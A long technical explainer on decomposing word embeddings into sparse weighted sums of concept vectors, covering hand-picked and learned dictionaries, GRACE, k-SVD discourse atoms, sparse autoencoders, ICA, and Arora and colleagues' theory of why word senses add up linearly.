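People can build the dictionary by choosing the concepts and finding a vector for each one. Alternatively, a program can learn the vectors from the embeddings, and people then work out what they mean. Zhang and colleagues used learned concepts in their decomposition of "apple", and names such as "fruit" and "dessert" were added afterwards.

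### Choosing the concepts by hand

The embedding of the word "fruit" is the obvious vector for the concept "fruit", but it contains some grammar and some figurative use along with the food meaning. The word is a singular noun, and it also appears in phrases like "the plan bore fruit".

Zhang and colleagues found the vocabulary word closest to each of twelve of their learned concept vectors. The similarities ranged from 0.80, for "fruit" and "mobile&IT", to 0.56, for "female", whose closest word is "dowager". It is hard to think of a suitable word for a grammatical concept. The closest word to their "superlative" vector is "meanest", which has a meaning beyond being a superlative.

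Averaging the embeddings of several words reduces anything peculiar to one of them. In the average of ten fruit names, the colour meaning of "orange" shrinks to a tenth. But the average keeps whatever the words have in common, which may include more than being fruit. If the names are all plural, such as "pears", "peaches" and "grapes", the average is partly a vector for plural nouns, and "tractors" will have a higher dot product with it than "tractor".

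Overlap becomes a problem when the list of chosen concepts is long. The example word from the previous section consisted of 1 "fruit", 1 "dessert", 2 "technology" and something outside the dictionary. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, "fruit" and "dessert" each had a weight of 0.69. If we add a near-synonym of "fruit" to the dictionary, "produce" = (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0), the weights become 1.06 for "produce", 0.26 for "dessert" and zero for "fruit". "Produce" lies between the other two vectors, so it can represent part of what both contributed with a smaller total weight, which lowers the penalty. The word hasn't changed, but a reader of the new sum would think it had little to do with dessert and nothing to do with fruit.

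A chosen list can also leave concepts out. Removing "dessert" from the same dictionary raised the weight of "fruit" and left the rest of "dessert" in the remainder. Even the fixed list of 38,400 concepts in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which is about reading concepts out of language models, covers only 25.7 per cent of a benchmark. A longer list would cover more, but filling the gaps tends to make the overlaps worse because each new entry competes with the existing ones.

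### Selecting a sufficient vocabulary

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. Their method, GRACE, decomposes embeddings of images and videos rather than words. It relies on models that embed images and text in the same space, so a word's embedding can serve as a concept vector for an image.

GRACE starts with the cosine between the picture and each concept in the list. Synonyms push most of these cosines above zero, so a small neural network scales down the concepts that matter little for that picture. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are therefore shares of a whole, whereas the numbers in the "apple" line only look like shares. Finally, GRACE adds up the weighted concept vectors and rotates the sum into the region of the space where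 the pictures lie.

GRACE is trained to make this sum preserve the relations between pictures. Two pictures that were similar before the decomposition should be similar after it, and each reconstructed embedding should be closer to its own original than to any other. The sum doesn't have to equal the original embedding. An exact match is impossible because picture vectors and text vectors are arranged differently, even in a shared space.

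In a separate analysis, Peirone and colleagues asked how much of their vocabulary they needed. For videos, it consisted of 2,139 common nouns and verbs from captions. They first calculated how many independent directions would capture a given proportion of the variation among the concept vectors. Then they selected that many concepts one at a time, always taking the one with the largest part not yet covered by those already selected. (The technical names for the two steps are singular value decomposition and QR factorisation with column pivoting.)

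The four toy concepts show how the selection works. All have length 1, so any of them could come first. Suppose the selection starts with "fruit". Removing the part of each other vector that points towards "fruit" leaves "technology" with length 1, "dessert" with 0.8 and "produce" with 0.28. The selection next chooses "technology", then "dessert". Nothing is then left of "produce", because it equals 0.75 "fruit" + 0.35 "dessert", so the selection can safely drop it.

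To test the reduced lists, Peirone and colleagues used 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in location, main action and other respects. They compared the ratings with similarities calculated from the concept weights:

| Vocabulary | Concepts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 2,139 | 0.56 |
| Selected to keep 90% of the variation | 343 | 0.51 |
| Selected to keep 50% of the variation | 79 | 0.42 |
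| List written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.52 |

Peirone and colleagues conclude that a few well-selected concepts are enough to avoid a significant loss. This is fair for the set of 343 concepts, but the set of 79 loses a quarter of the correlation. They also asked GPT-5.4, a language model, for concepts likely to occur in videos of human activities. That list involved no geometric selection and did about as well as the 343 concepts.

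"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. The procedure uses only the concept vectors, not the embeddings they are supposed to describe, so the selected concepts can stand in for the rest of the list but can't represent anything the full list misses. In the toy space, no selection from "fruit", "dessert", "produce" and "technology" would account for the word's fourth entry.

### Learning the concepts from the embeddings

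Dictionary learning avoids the choice of a list. It looks for the concept vectors that allow short sums to reproduce a whole vocabulary of embeddings as closely as possible. Both the concept vectors and the weights are unknown at the start, and each depends on the other. The usual solution is to begin with arbitrary concept vectors and alternate between two calculations:

1. Keep the concept vectors fixed and calculate sparse weights for the words.
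2. Keep the weights fixed and change the concept vectors so that the remainders shrink.

This works because a single concept vector can shorten the remainders of many words. If the current dictionary has no good vector for fruit, the remainders of "pears", "grapes" and "plums" will all point in a similar direction. Turning one concept vector in that direction shortens all three, so the program can find a fruit concept without being given one.

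Dictionary learning resembles clustering. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues point out that if each word could use only one concept, dictionary learning would sort the vocabulary into groups, with the concept vectors at their centres. Allowing several concepts per word lets the groups overlap, so "apple" can be grouped with both "pear" and "phone".

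### The recipe behind the "apple" line

Zhang and colleagues learned 1,000 concept vectors from 300-number embeddings. In each round, their program draws 100 words and calculates their weights with FISTA at λ = 0.5. It then reduces the squared length of the remainders by moving each concept vector one step towards the remainders of the words that use it. Words with a higher weight on the concept have more influence on the step. The program adjusts the step size for each concept so that heavily used concepts don't move too far.

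No concept vector may be longer than 1. Without this limit, the program could repeatedly halve the penalty by doubling the length of every concept vector and halving every weight, which would leave the sums unchanged.

The program draws the words in each batch in proportion to their frequency in the training text, so a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text appears about once in every batch. Training ran for 200,000 rounds, or 20 million draws, which took two to three hours on a single graphics card. A word that occurs once in a million words would be drawn only about 20 times in total, so the dictionary suits common words better than rare ones.

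Several of the resulting concept vectors can have nearly the same meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them into groups by how often words use them together. For concepts i and j they calculated

W_ij = Σ f_w × (α_wi / σ_i) × (α_wj / σ_j)

where the sum runs over all words w, f_w is the word's frequency, α_wi is its weight on concept i, and σ_i is the typical size of that concept's weights. The result is 0 if no word uses both concepts and approaches 1 if the two rise and fall together. This is a cosine between two concepts' weights across the vocabulary, so it can be high even when the concept vectors themselves point in different directions.

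They kept only the largest values for each concept and treated them as links in a network. Spectral clustering, a standard method for finding tightly linked groups in a network, then produced groups such as "past tense" and "singular form". This method can separate related concepts, because sparsity favors giving a word only one of two near-duplicates. The two concepts then appear together less often than their similar meanings would suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that similar concepts still tend to occur together, but they suspect that related concepts ended up in different groups in a few of their tests.

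### Atoms of discourse

Arora and colleagues had already used a different method to learn a dictionary from word embeddings. They call their concept vectors "atoms of discourse", where "discourse" means roughly the topic of a text at a given point. Their embeddings also had 300 numbers per word, but they trained them with their own embedding method on 3 billion words of Wikipedia.

The concept vectors come from an algorithm called k-SVD. It calculates each word's weights, typically by matching pursuit, with a cap on the number of concepts per word. It then updates the concept vectors one at a time. To update "fruit", for example, it takes every word with a nonzero weight on "fruit", subtracts the contributions of all the other concepts, and finds the single direction that best fits what is left. Suppose there are two such words, and the subtraction leaves (2, 1) for one and (4, 2) for the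 other. Both point in the same direction, so the new "fruit" vector is (0.89, 0.45), which has length 1, and the two words' weights become 2.24 and 4.47. In real data, the leftovers don't all point in the same direction, so the algorithm chooses the direction with the smallest total squared error.

Arora and colleagues allowed each word at most five atoms. Letting the number vary, for instance with the word's frequency, gave no better results. They argue that the limit should be low because, when a word's atoms point in fairly different directions, the squares of its weights add up to no more than about the squared length of its vector. Five equal weights could each be 45 per cent of the vector's length, but 20 could each be only 22 per cent, and such small contributions are hard to tell from noise.

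Arora and colleagues based the size of the dictionary, about 2,000 atoms, on repeated runs with different random starting points. When they merged the dictionaries from several runs and removed duplicates, the total hardly grew, which suggested that they had found most of the atoms.

They did not restrict the signs of the weights, yet most came out positive. They suggest that the topics a word appears in explain its use better than those it doesn't appear in. This result gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' decision to rule out negative weights from the start.

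A limit of five atoms per word is enough to capture several meanings of "tie", but it also leaves room for a mistake. One atom is close to "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat", and another to "wires" and "cables". Two concern sport, one close to "season" and "teams" and the other to "scoreline" and "goalless". The fifth is close to "operatic", "soprano" and "mezzo", which Arora and colleagues count as a mistake. They report that the last atom or two are often wrong. The algorithm can use fewer than five atoms, but it will add a fifth if that improves accuracy a little, whether or not the word has a fifth meaning.

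### Giving names to the vectors

A learned concept vector starts as a column of 300 numbers with an index. The concept later named "mobile&IT" had index 296, and "fruit" had index 582. To name a concept, Zhang and colleagues multiply each word's weight on it by the word's frequency and sort the words by the result. They keep the top words that together make up 20 per cent of the total, usually about 100 words, and a person looks for what these words have in common.

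The ranking accounts for a word's frequency as well as its weight, so a word with a weight of 1 counts as much as one with a weight of 4 that is a quarter as common. Without this adjustment, obscure words could displace the familiar ones that make a list easy to understand.

The lists for the two best-known parts of "apple" look like this:

| | "mobile&IT" | "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| First twelve words | ipad, iphone, ios, itunes, apple, android, app, ipod, airplay, 3g, 4s, apps | fruit, fruits, pears, oranges, apples, peaches, grapes, apple, ripe, plums, bananas, mandarin |
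| Some words further down | kindle, netflix, blackberry, facebook, gps, steve | tomatoes, watermelon, lemons, canning |
| Some neighbours of the vector | firefox, symbian, toshiba, ubuntu | quinces, onion, pickles, custard |

Both names are reasonable, but "mobile&IT" is rather broad, since seven of the first ten words are Apple itself or its products and services. Someone else might have named the concept "Apple and its competitors", and finding it in the vector for "apple" would then seem less like a discovery. The program also learned the concept from a set of words that includes "apple", which is a fairly common word.

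The last row of the table lists words whose embeddings are close to the concept vectors. "Onion" and "pickles" have something in common with fruit, but a word can be close to a concept vector without having much weight on it if other concepts account for the similarity. Arora and colleagues name their atoms from the closest words, so they would have seen a list more like the last row than the first. The same vector can therefore get different names depending on the naming method.

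Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that naming is somewhat subjective, though less so for grammatical concepts. For example, the name "superlative" is hard to dispute for their list of about 70 words, which includes "strongest", "funniest", "youngest" and "sharpest". But each concept's list covers only a fifth of the concept's total weighted use, so a name that fits every listed word may poorly describe the other four fifths.

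Zhang and colleagues left just under 10 per cent of the concepts they learned unnamed. Besides the weak, widespread ones mentioned earlier, a few of these seem to group rare words or frequent words regardless of meaning. Zhang and colleagues think that some unnamed concepts might make sense with more effort, and that others may have arisen because they drew common words more often.

Arora and colleagues excluded around 100 atoms, out of 2,000, that were either used by many words or not close to any word. They suspect that these atoms capture patterns missing from their theory of language, such as grammar and the behaviour of very common words like "the".

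This difference in treatment affects where an unnamed concept's contribution to a word appears. Zhang and colleagues' unnamed concepts still have weights, so in a line like the one for "apple" they would be part of "other". If somebody deletes such a concept from the dictionary and leaves the remaining weights alone, its contribution moves into the remainder. If they recalculate the weights, other concepts, such as "fruit", may take over some of it.

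The two recipes side by side:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| How the weights stay sparse | price of 0.5 per unit of weight | at most five atoms per word |
| Negative weights | forbidden | allowed but uncommon |
| Influence of a word on the dictionary | proportional to its frequency | equal for all words |
| Source of the names | words with the most frequency-weighted use | words closest to the vector |
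| Vectors without a clear meaning | under 10% | around 100 |

### From word factors to sparse autoencoders

Both groups built on earlier work. Dictionary learning became well known in the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to learn a sparse code for natural images. Olshausen later joined Zhang and colleagues in applying the idea to words. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell factorised a table of word statistics into sparse, non-negative numbers, which made the individual dimensions easier to interpret. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to finished word embeddings and proposed using the weights as a new representation of each word. According to Zhang and colleagues, Faruqui's weights were binary, so a concept was either on or off. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE, which used a neural network called a k-sparse autoencoder for the same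 purpose.

The sparse autoencoders from the previous section continue this line of work. In its basic form, such an autoencoder computes

α = max(0, Ex + b)

and reproduces the embedding as Φα. Here E is the encoder's table, b contains its constants and Φ is the dictionary. Training adjusts all three together to keep both the remainder x − Φα and the total weight small.

Learning the dictionary takes much more computing power than calculating the weights in one pass. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It contains tens of millions of concept vectors, and training it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

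Nobody can name tens of millions of vectors by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the labels from examples of text where each concept is active. Peirone and colleagues object that such labels can be too broad or too simple. Liu and Han give an example from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these labels, where one concept in Gemma was labeled "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who was passionate about books and travel, 77 for the same sentence about a man, and about 41 for one about a man who liked cars and football. The concept seems to respond to more than encouragement, and may not respond to encouragement at all.

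### Independent component analysis

Liu and Han advocate independent component analysis (ICA), a method from the 1990s that takes less computation and needs neither an encoder nor a sparsity penalty. ICA searches for directions along which the distribution of the embeddings' values is as far from a bell curve as possible. A random direction mixes many concepts, so its values tend towards a bell curve. If only a few words involve a concept, most words will have values near zero in its direction and a few will have very large ones.

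Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each. The procedure subtracts the average vector and then "whitens" the data, which means rotating and rescaling the space so that all coordinates vary equally and none are correlated. A further rotation makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Each of the 300 new axes is treated as a concept, and its highest-scoring words suggest a name. The paper shows five axes, taken at regular intervals from the list, which concern France, payments, guns, Canada and decimals.

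Naming the axes depends on the last rotation. Principal component analysis (PCA) omits this rotation and orders its axes by how much the data varies along them. Yamagiwa and colleagues found no clear meaning in the corresponding PCA axes, although both sets of axes give the same cosine between any two words.

In the whitened space the ICA axes are at right angles, so the overlaps that complicated the calculation of weights disappear and a dot product gives the right weight. Using all 300 axes leaves no remainder, because 300 independent directions can reproduce any list of 300 numbers. But the sum is no longer short, because almost every word has a nonzero value on almost every axis.

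For example, when Yamagiwa and colleagues scale the vector for "ultraviolet" to length 1, its largest values are 0.535 for "spectrum", 0.265 for "chemistry" and 0.220 for "space". They use a statistical test, corrected for checking 300 axes at once, to decide which values are too large to be chance. At the usual 5 per cent level, a value has to exceed about 0.21, so these three pass and "biology", at 0.142, does not. The squares of the three values add up to 0.40, which leaves 60 per cent of the squared length spread over the other 297 axes, none of which passes the test. A decomposition without a remainder can therefore leave most of a word without a clear explanation, and all of that would fall under "other".

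The decomposition partly separates the meanings of a word that has several. "Light" has high values for "spectrum" and "function words", and a value of 0.230 for "boxing", presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight.

Liu and Han found similar mixtures in the fixed embeddings that language models start with. In Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" share a "royal" component, and "queen" also has a "woman, female" component. Some of the strongest components are about spelling, such as "letter K" for "king" and "letter Q" for "queen". In GPT-2, the embedding of "bank" has a "letter B" component along with components for mortgages and places.

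They also tested the names more strictly than the earlier studies. They sampled 150 components at random from three language models, wrote a label for each, and checked it against new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component. They labeled 127 with high confidence, and eight remained unclear. A second expert later rechecked those 127 labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported. Most of these components come from later stages of the models, where the vectors depend on context, so the figures don't apply directly to word embeddings.

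Liu and Han then compared ICA with public sparse autoencoders on the same three models. When they used only a few concepts to predict a property of a text, such as the topic of a news article, ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and did better than PCA and ITDA, the matching-pursuit method of Leask and colleagues. In another test, they removed the concepts most linked to one topic and measured whether information about other topics remained. ICA did better when they removed few or moderately many concepts, but the autoencoders caught up or overtook it as the number grew. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone because its results can depend on the settings. Because they also developed the ICA software, an independent comparison would be useful.

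The two methods find partly different concepts. For most ICA components, the closest vector in the autoencoder's dictionary was only moderately similar. In a few examples, the cosine similarity was around 0.1, and the closest vector was inactive on the text where the ICA component was strongest.

The main limitation of standard ICA is that it can't find more components than the space has dimensions. For the GloVe vectors behind the "apple" line, that means at most 300, while Zhang and colleagues learned 1,000 concepts from the same vectors. With so few components for the whole vocabulary, "fruit", "dessert" and "organism" might well have to share one.

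## Why should the meanings of a word add up?

With 1,000 concept vectors in 300 dimensions, some weighted sum will come close to almost any list of 300 numbers, so finding one for "apple" proves little. It is harder to explain why a sum of only a few concept vectors should include the word's separate meanings. GloVe fits its vectors to the logarithms of counts, word2vec uses another nonlinear calculation, and neither adds a fruit vector to a company vector.

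Arora and colleagues nevertheless argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. To define these sense vectors, they imagine replacing every "apple" in the training text with "apple-company" or "apple-fruit", depending on its meaning. Training on the relabelled text, with the vectors of all other words held fixed, would give each sense its own vector. The ordinary "apple" vector should then lie close to a weighted sum of the two, with no negative weights. The final version of their paper, from 2018, derives this from a model of how text is generated.

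### A random walk through topics

The model assumes that a text is about something at every point, and it represents this topic by a vector c in the same space as the words. The topic drifts slowly as the text goes on, which is why Arora and colleagues call the process a random walk. Within a window of n words the topic stays the same, and each word appears with probability

Pr[w | c] = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

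where v_w is the vector of word w and Z_c is the number that makes the probabilities of all words add up to 1. A word is therefore likelier the more its vector points towards the topic. If "pie" has a dot product of 5 with the current topic and "oven" has 3, "pie" is about 7.4 times as likely as "oven".

The model needs two more assumptions. The first is that topics follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, whose covariance matrix Σ describes how widely they vary in each direction. The second is that Z_c is roughly Z exp(‖c‖²), where Z is the same for every topic, so Z_c depends on the length of c but not on its direction.

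### From average context to word vector

Theorem 1 of the paper connects a word to its surroundings. Take every window that contains "apple", average the word vectors in each, and then average the results over all windows. Call the outcome u. The theorem states that

v_apple ≈ A u

where A is a linear map, meaning a fixed table of numbers that multiplies a vector. The same A works for every word. The proof has four steps:

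1. Work out what a single word reveals about the topic. Bayes' rule combines the Gaussian distribution of topics with the probability of the word, and the result is another Gaussian. Its mean is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w, where I is the table that leaves a vector unchanged.
2. Do the same for a whole window. The mean is now (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v₁ + … + v_n), which depends only on the sum of the n word vectors.
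3. Average the result of step 2 over all windows that contain w. This has to equal the result of step 1, because both are the expected topic given that w is present.
4. Set the two equal and solve for v_w, which gives A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

In a direction where topics have variance s, the map multiplies by (n + 2ns)/(1 + 2ns). With windows of 20 words, this factor is 14.6 when s is 0.01 but only 1.5 when s is 1. The map therefore gives less relative weight to the directions in which topics vary most, which belong to common topics and common words. In real data, "with", "as" and "the" lie close to the direction that the map shrinks most.

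Arora and colleagues illustrate the effect with the word "access". They sorted 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing it into five clusters and looked up the words closest to the centre of each. For one cluster, these were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied the map, the closest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

They also tested the theorem on GloVe vectors. For each word, they averaged the 20-word windows around its occurrences in a sample of Wikipedia paragraphs, giving frequent words less influence. They fitted A on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without A, it was about 0.58. This is good evidence for the linear relation even if the random walk is a poor description of how people write,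 because the test uses only contexts and trained vectors.

### From contexts to senses

Once a word's vector depends linearly on its average context, the senses add up almost automatically. Suppose that 70 per cent of the uses of "apple" in a corpus mean the company and 30 per cent mean the fruit. Of 10,000 windows, about 7,000 then come from texts about the company and 3,000 from texts about the fruit. The average over all of them is 0.7 times the average company window plus 0.3 times the average fruit window. Applying A to both sides gives

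v_apple ≈ 0.7 v_company + 0.3 v_fruit

This is Theorem 2. In general, for two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times,

v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) v₂

A random sample of windows won't split exactly 70 to 30, and averages over few windows are noisy, but both errors shrink as the corpus grows. If the company vector were (6, 0, 1) and the fruit vector (0, 5, 1), the vector for "apple" would be (4.2, 1.5, 1). The third entry stays at 1 because both senses have the same value there.

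Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, writes the same formula for three senses of "bank": a financial institution, the edge of a river and a long seat. He notes that Arora and colleagues explicitly prove only the two-sense case, but that the same argument covers more senses. The sense vectors don't have to be at right angles, which matters for related senses, such as "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat, whose vectors probably overlap a good deal.

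### What the weight of a concept measures

Arora and colleagues connect the concepts in the "apple" line to the senses in Theorem 2 through discourse atoms, the concept vectors they learned from word embeddings. The vector for a clothing topic should have a high dot product with the vectors for "shoe", "jacket" and the clothing sense of "tie", so it can represent that sense. But one sense can need several atoms, since their experiments suggest that the topic at a typical place in a text combines three or four.

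Suppose, then, that each sense vector is a weighted sum of concepts with its own remainder. Write a_company for the list of concept weights in the company sense and a_fruit for the list in the fruit sense. Putting these into the formula for "apple" gives

v_apple ≈ Φ(0.7 a_company + 0.3 a_fruit) + 0.7 ε_company + 0.3 ε_fruit

The weight of any concept in the word is therefore

weight = Σ (frequency of the sense) × (strength of the concept in that sense)

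with the sum running over the senses. If the strengths aren't negative, the weights can't be either, since frequencies never are. This gives Zhang and colleagues' ban on negative weights some theoretical support.

The following strengths are invented, but they show how the formula works in the corpus with 70 per cent company uses:

| Concept | Strength in the company sense | Strength in the fruit sense | Weight in "apple" | Share of weight |
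|---|---|---|---|---|
| mobile&IT | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 28% |
| fruit | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| business | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 19% |
| singular noun | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 13% |
| organism | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 12% |
| dessert | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 8% |

"Mobile&IT" gets 28 per cent of the weight, although 70 per cent of the uses mean the company. The weight of the company sense is spread across several concepts, just as that of the fruit sense is spread across "fruit", "organism" and "dessert".

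For the same reason, the 0.22 for "mobile&IT" in the printed line is not the proportion of uses that mean the company. Adding up all the concepts of a sense doesn't give that proportion either. In the table, the two concepts that belong only to the company have 47 per cent of the weight, because the invented fruit sense has larger strengths. One weight also isn't enough to work out a frequency, because a weight of 2.1 could come from a concept with strength 3 in 70 per cent of uses or strength 7 in 30 per cent.

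The strengths may depend on how common the sense is. *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) found that when vectors are trained separately for each sense, more frequent senses tend to have longer vectors. The test used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Choosing the sense with the longest vector was a good way to guess a word's most frequent sense. For ambiguous nouns that occur at least three times in SemCor, its accuracy was more than 35 per cent higher than that of the next best method. The relation was weaker for rare words. If it holds for "apple", a common sense contributes more to the word's vector both because it is more frequent and because its own vector is longer.

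The formula also assumes that the method for finding weights recovers this particular sum, which an L1 penalty may not do. With the penalty of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues used, the 0.6 for "dessert" would shrink to 0.1 if the concept were at right angles to the others. A sense that accounts for 5 per cent of uses would get a weight only if its concept had a strength above 10, and the average word vector in their data has a length of 7.2. If training weighted senses by frequency, most rare senses would therefore end up entirely in the remainder.

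### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The model treats writing as drawing words at random around a topic, which is not how people write. The order of words in a window makes no difference in the model, so "apple pie" and "pie apple" are equally likely. The model captures grammar only to the extent that grammar resembles a topic.

The assumption about Z_c is also questionable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it requires word vectors to be spread fairly evenly over all directions. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object to an earlier random-walk theory from Arora's group, which assumed a perfectly even spread. Under that assumption, the main independent patterns in a table of word co-occurrences would all be equally strong. In Wikipedia their strengths vary widely, and the strongest ones have recognisable meanings.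 Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2018 model, because Σ lets topics vary more in some directions than in others, but the assumption about Z_c still requires a fairly even spread of word vectors.

Ambiguous words cause a further difficulty. The model gives each word one vector, so the word's probability peaks at one topic and declines in every direction from there. If "apple-company" and "apple-fruit" each behave this way and their topics are far apart, the probability of plain "apple" has two peaks, which no single vector can reproduce. The random walk model therefore can't be exactly true of both the separate senses and the merged word. The averaging argument still works if the linear map holds for ambiguous words, and the GloVe test suggests that it holds well for words in general.

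Differences between embedding methods are less of a problem for the theory. According to Arora and colleagues, GloVe and word2vec would produce the model's word vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix. This multiplication preserves weighted sums, so the senses would still add up with the same weights.

### Do rare senses get more than their share?

The logarithm gives another reason to doubt the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first version of Arora and colleagues' paper (2016) used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Some embedding methods train the dot product of two word vectors to match their PMI.

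Suppose the fruit sense of "apple" occurs near "pie" 100 times more often than chance would predict, and the company sense never does. If 30 per cent of uses of "apple" mean the fruit, the merged word occurs near "pie" 30 times more often than chance. Its PMI with "pie" is log 30 = 3.4, which is 74 per cent of the fruit sense's log 100 = 4.6. A frequency-weighted average of the two sense vectors would give a dot product with "pie" of only 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.4, assuming the company vector's dot product with "pie" is zero.

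From calculations like this, the 2016 version concluded that the merged vector is still close to a weighted sum of the two separate vectors, but that the weights depend on the logarithms of the senses' frequencies. In its experiments, which merged pairs of unrelated words, the more common word had a weight of about 1 and the rarer one about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of their frequencies. With a ratio of 70 to 30, the weights are 1 and 0.82, or 55 and 45 per cent of their total, which is much closer to equal than the frequencies are. Even a word 50 times rarer than its partner would have a weight of 0.15.

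This could change the order of the concepts as well as their sizes. With weights of 1 and 0.82, the invented strengths give "mobile&IT" a weight of 3 and "fruit" a weight of 4.1. "Fruit" would then be the largest concept in "apple" even though most uses of the word refer to the company.

### Testing the sum on merged and real words

Experiments can check whether the vectors add up without settling these weights. For the 2018 version, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words, called pseudowords. They chose random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either member with a single new token, and trained a vector for each token. They then compared these vectors with the ones predicted from the original pairs. The average cosines were:

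| Pairs merged | GloVe | Arora and colleagues' own embedding method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Merging 30,000 pairs affects 60,000 words, which is most of the vocabulary. Nearly every pseudoword then has other pseudowords as neighbours, so the contexts also become ambiguous. A cosine of 0.77 is respectable under these conditions, but it leaves up to about 41 per cent of the squared length unexplained, compared with 17 per cent at 0.91.

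These cosines are better evidence for the sum than for the particular weights. If two sense vectors have equal length and are at right angles, a mixture of 70 and 30 per cent has a cosine of 0.96 with a mixture of 55 and 45 per cent, so even seriously wrong weights would lower the score only slightly. Random pairs are also an easier test than most real ambiguity, because the two words seldom share contexts.

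Ideally, a test on real ambiguous words would use a large corpus with every use labeled by hand. Arora and colleagues used a less laborious substitute based on WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words. They turned the short text that WordNet gives for each sense into a vector. Then they measured how close each word's vector came to the span of its sense vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

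A cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 is far above chance. For a word with five senses, five random directions in a 300-dimensional space would give a cosine of about 0.13. But up to about 42 to 48 per cent of the squared length still lies outside the span of the sense vectors, even though the test allows any weights, including negative ones. Part of this gap must come from the sense vectors, because a definition and an example or two are a crude substitute for thousands of real contexts. WordNet may also lack senses that occur in the corpus, such as product names. The test doesn't measure how much of the gap would remain with better sense vectors, so it doesn't show that nearly half of a word lies outside its meanings.

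### Which senses survive in one vector?

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, came closer to the labelled corpus of the thought experiment. Wikipedia's editors link many nouns to articles, and the linked article shows what the noun means. For example, "apple" might link to the fruit in a sentence about juice and to the company in a sentence about smartwatches. The researchers assigned each linked noun to one of 34 broad classes, such as food, organization or living thing, and treated these classes as senses. Their dataset, WIKI-PSE, comes from a corpus of 550 million tokens.

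They trained an ordinary vector for each linked noun and a separate vector for each of its classes, so "apple" had a food vector and an organization vector. They then combined each word's class vectors into two artificial word vectors, one with equal weights and the other weighted by frequency, as in Theorem 2. They used small neural networks to predict all of a word's classes from its vector alone, and others to predict whether it had more than one class. In a further test, a program used the vectors to identify what type of thing a name refers to in a given sentence.

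| Vector for the word | Finding its classes (F1 score) | Detecting ambiguity (accuracy) | Typing names in sentences (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.844 | 97.1% | 61.6 |
| Ordinary trained vector | 0.790 | 81.2% | 64.6 |
| Sum weighted by frequency | 0.763 | 81.1% | 65.4 |

(F1 combines how many of the true classes a program finds with how many of its answers are correct. The maximum is 1.)

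The ordinary vector scores between the two sums on every test, though on ambiguity it is nearly level with the frequency-weighted sum. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that training weights the senses somewhere between equally and by frequency. This fits the logarithmic weights better than it fits Theorem 2. The evidence is indirect, since the networks' scores depend on more than the weights, but the order reverses in the last column, as one would expect, because the dominant meaning is usually the right one there. With the equal sum, the program labeled "Friday" as a location in a sentence about an announcement, because there is also a Friday Mountain.

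How well a vector preserves a sense depends heavily on how common the sense is. With ordinary vectors, the networks' success at finding a class dropped sharply when the class made up less than 30 per cent of a word's uses. With frequency-weighted sums, the sharp drop began below 40 per cent of uses. With equal sums, success declined more gradually, and the networks still found about 90 per cent of the classes at 30 per cent of uses. In the corpus where 70 per cent of the uses of "apple" mean the company, the fruit sense would make up 30 per cent, the point below which ordinary vectors preserve a sense much less well.

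More text doesn't necessarily help. On a smaller set of words, GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens scored 0.685 at finding classes, compared with 0.715 for the ordinary vectors from WIKI-PSE and 0.767 for the equal sums. A larger corpus contains more examples of a rare sense, but also more of the common one, so the rare sense's share may stay the same.

A class that the networks miss may still be in the vector. The networks did better than simpler linear classifiers, so the method of reading a vector affects which senses can be found in it. A weighted sum of concepts is another such method, and its threshold could be different.

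### Why the concepts within a sense add up

Theorem 2 explains why the vector for "apple" combines a company vector with a fruit vector, but not why the fruit vector should itself be a sum of "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". Korchinski and colleagues give a possible reason in their theory of why analogies hold between word vectors. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

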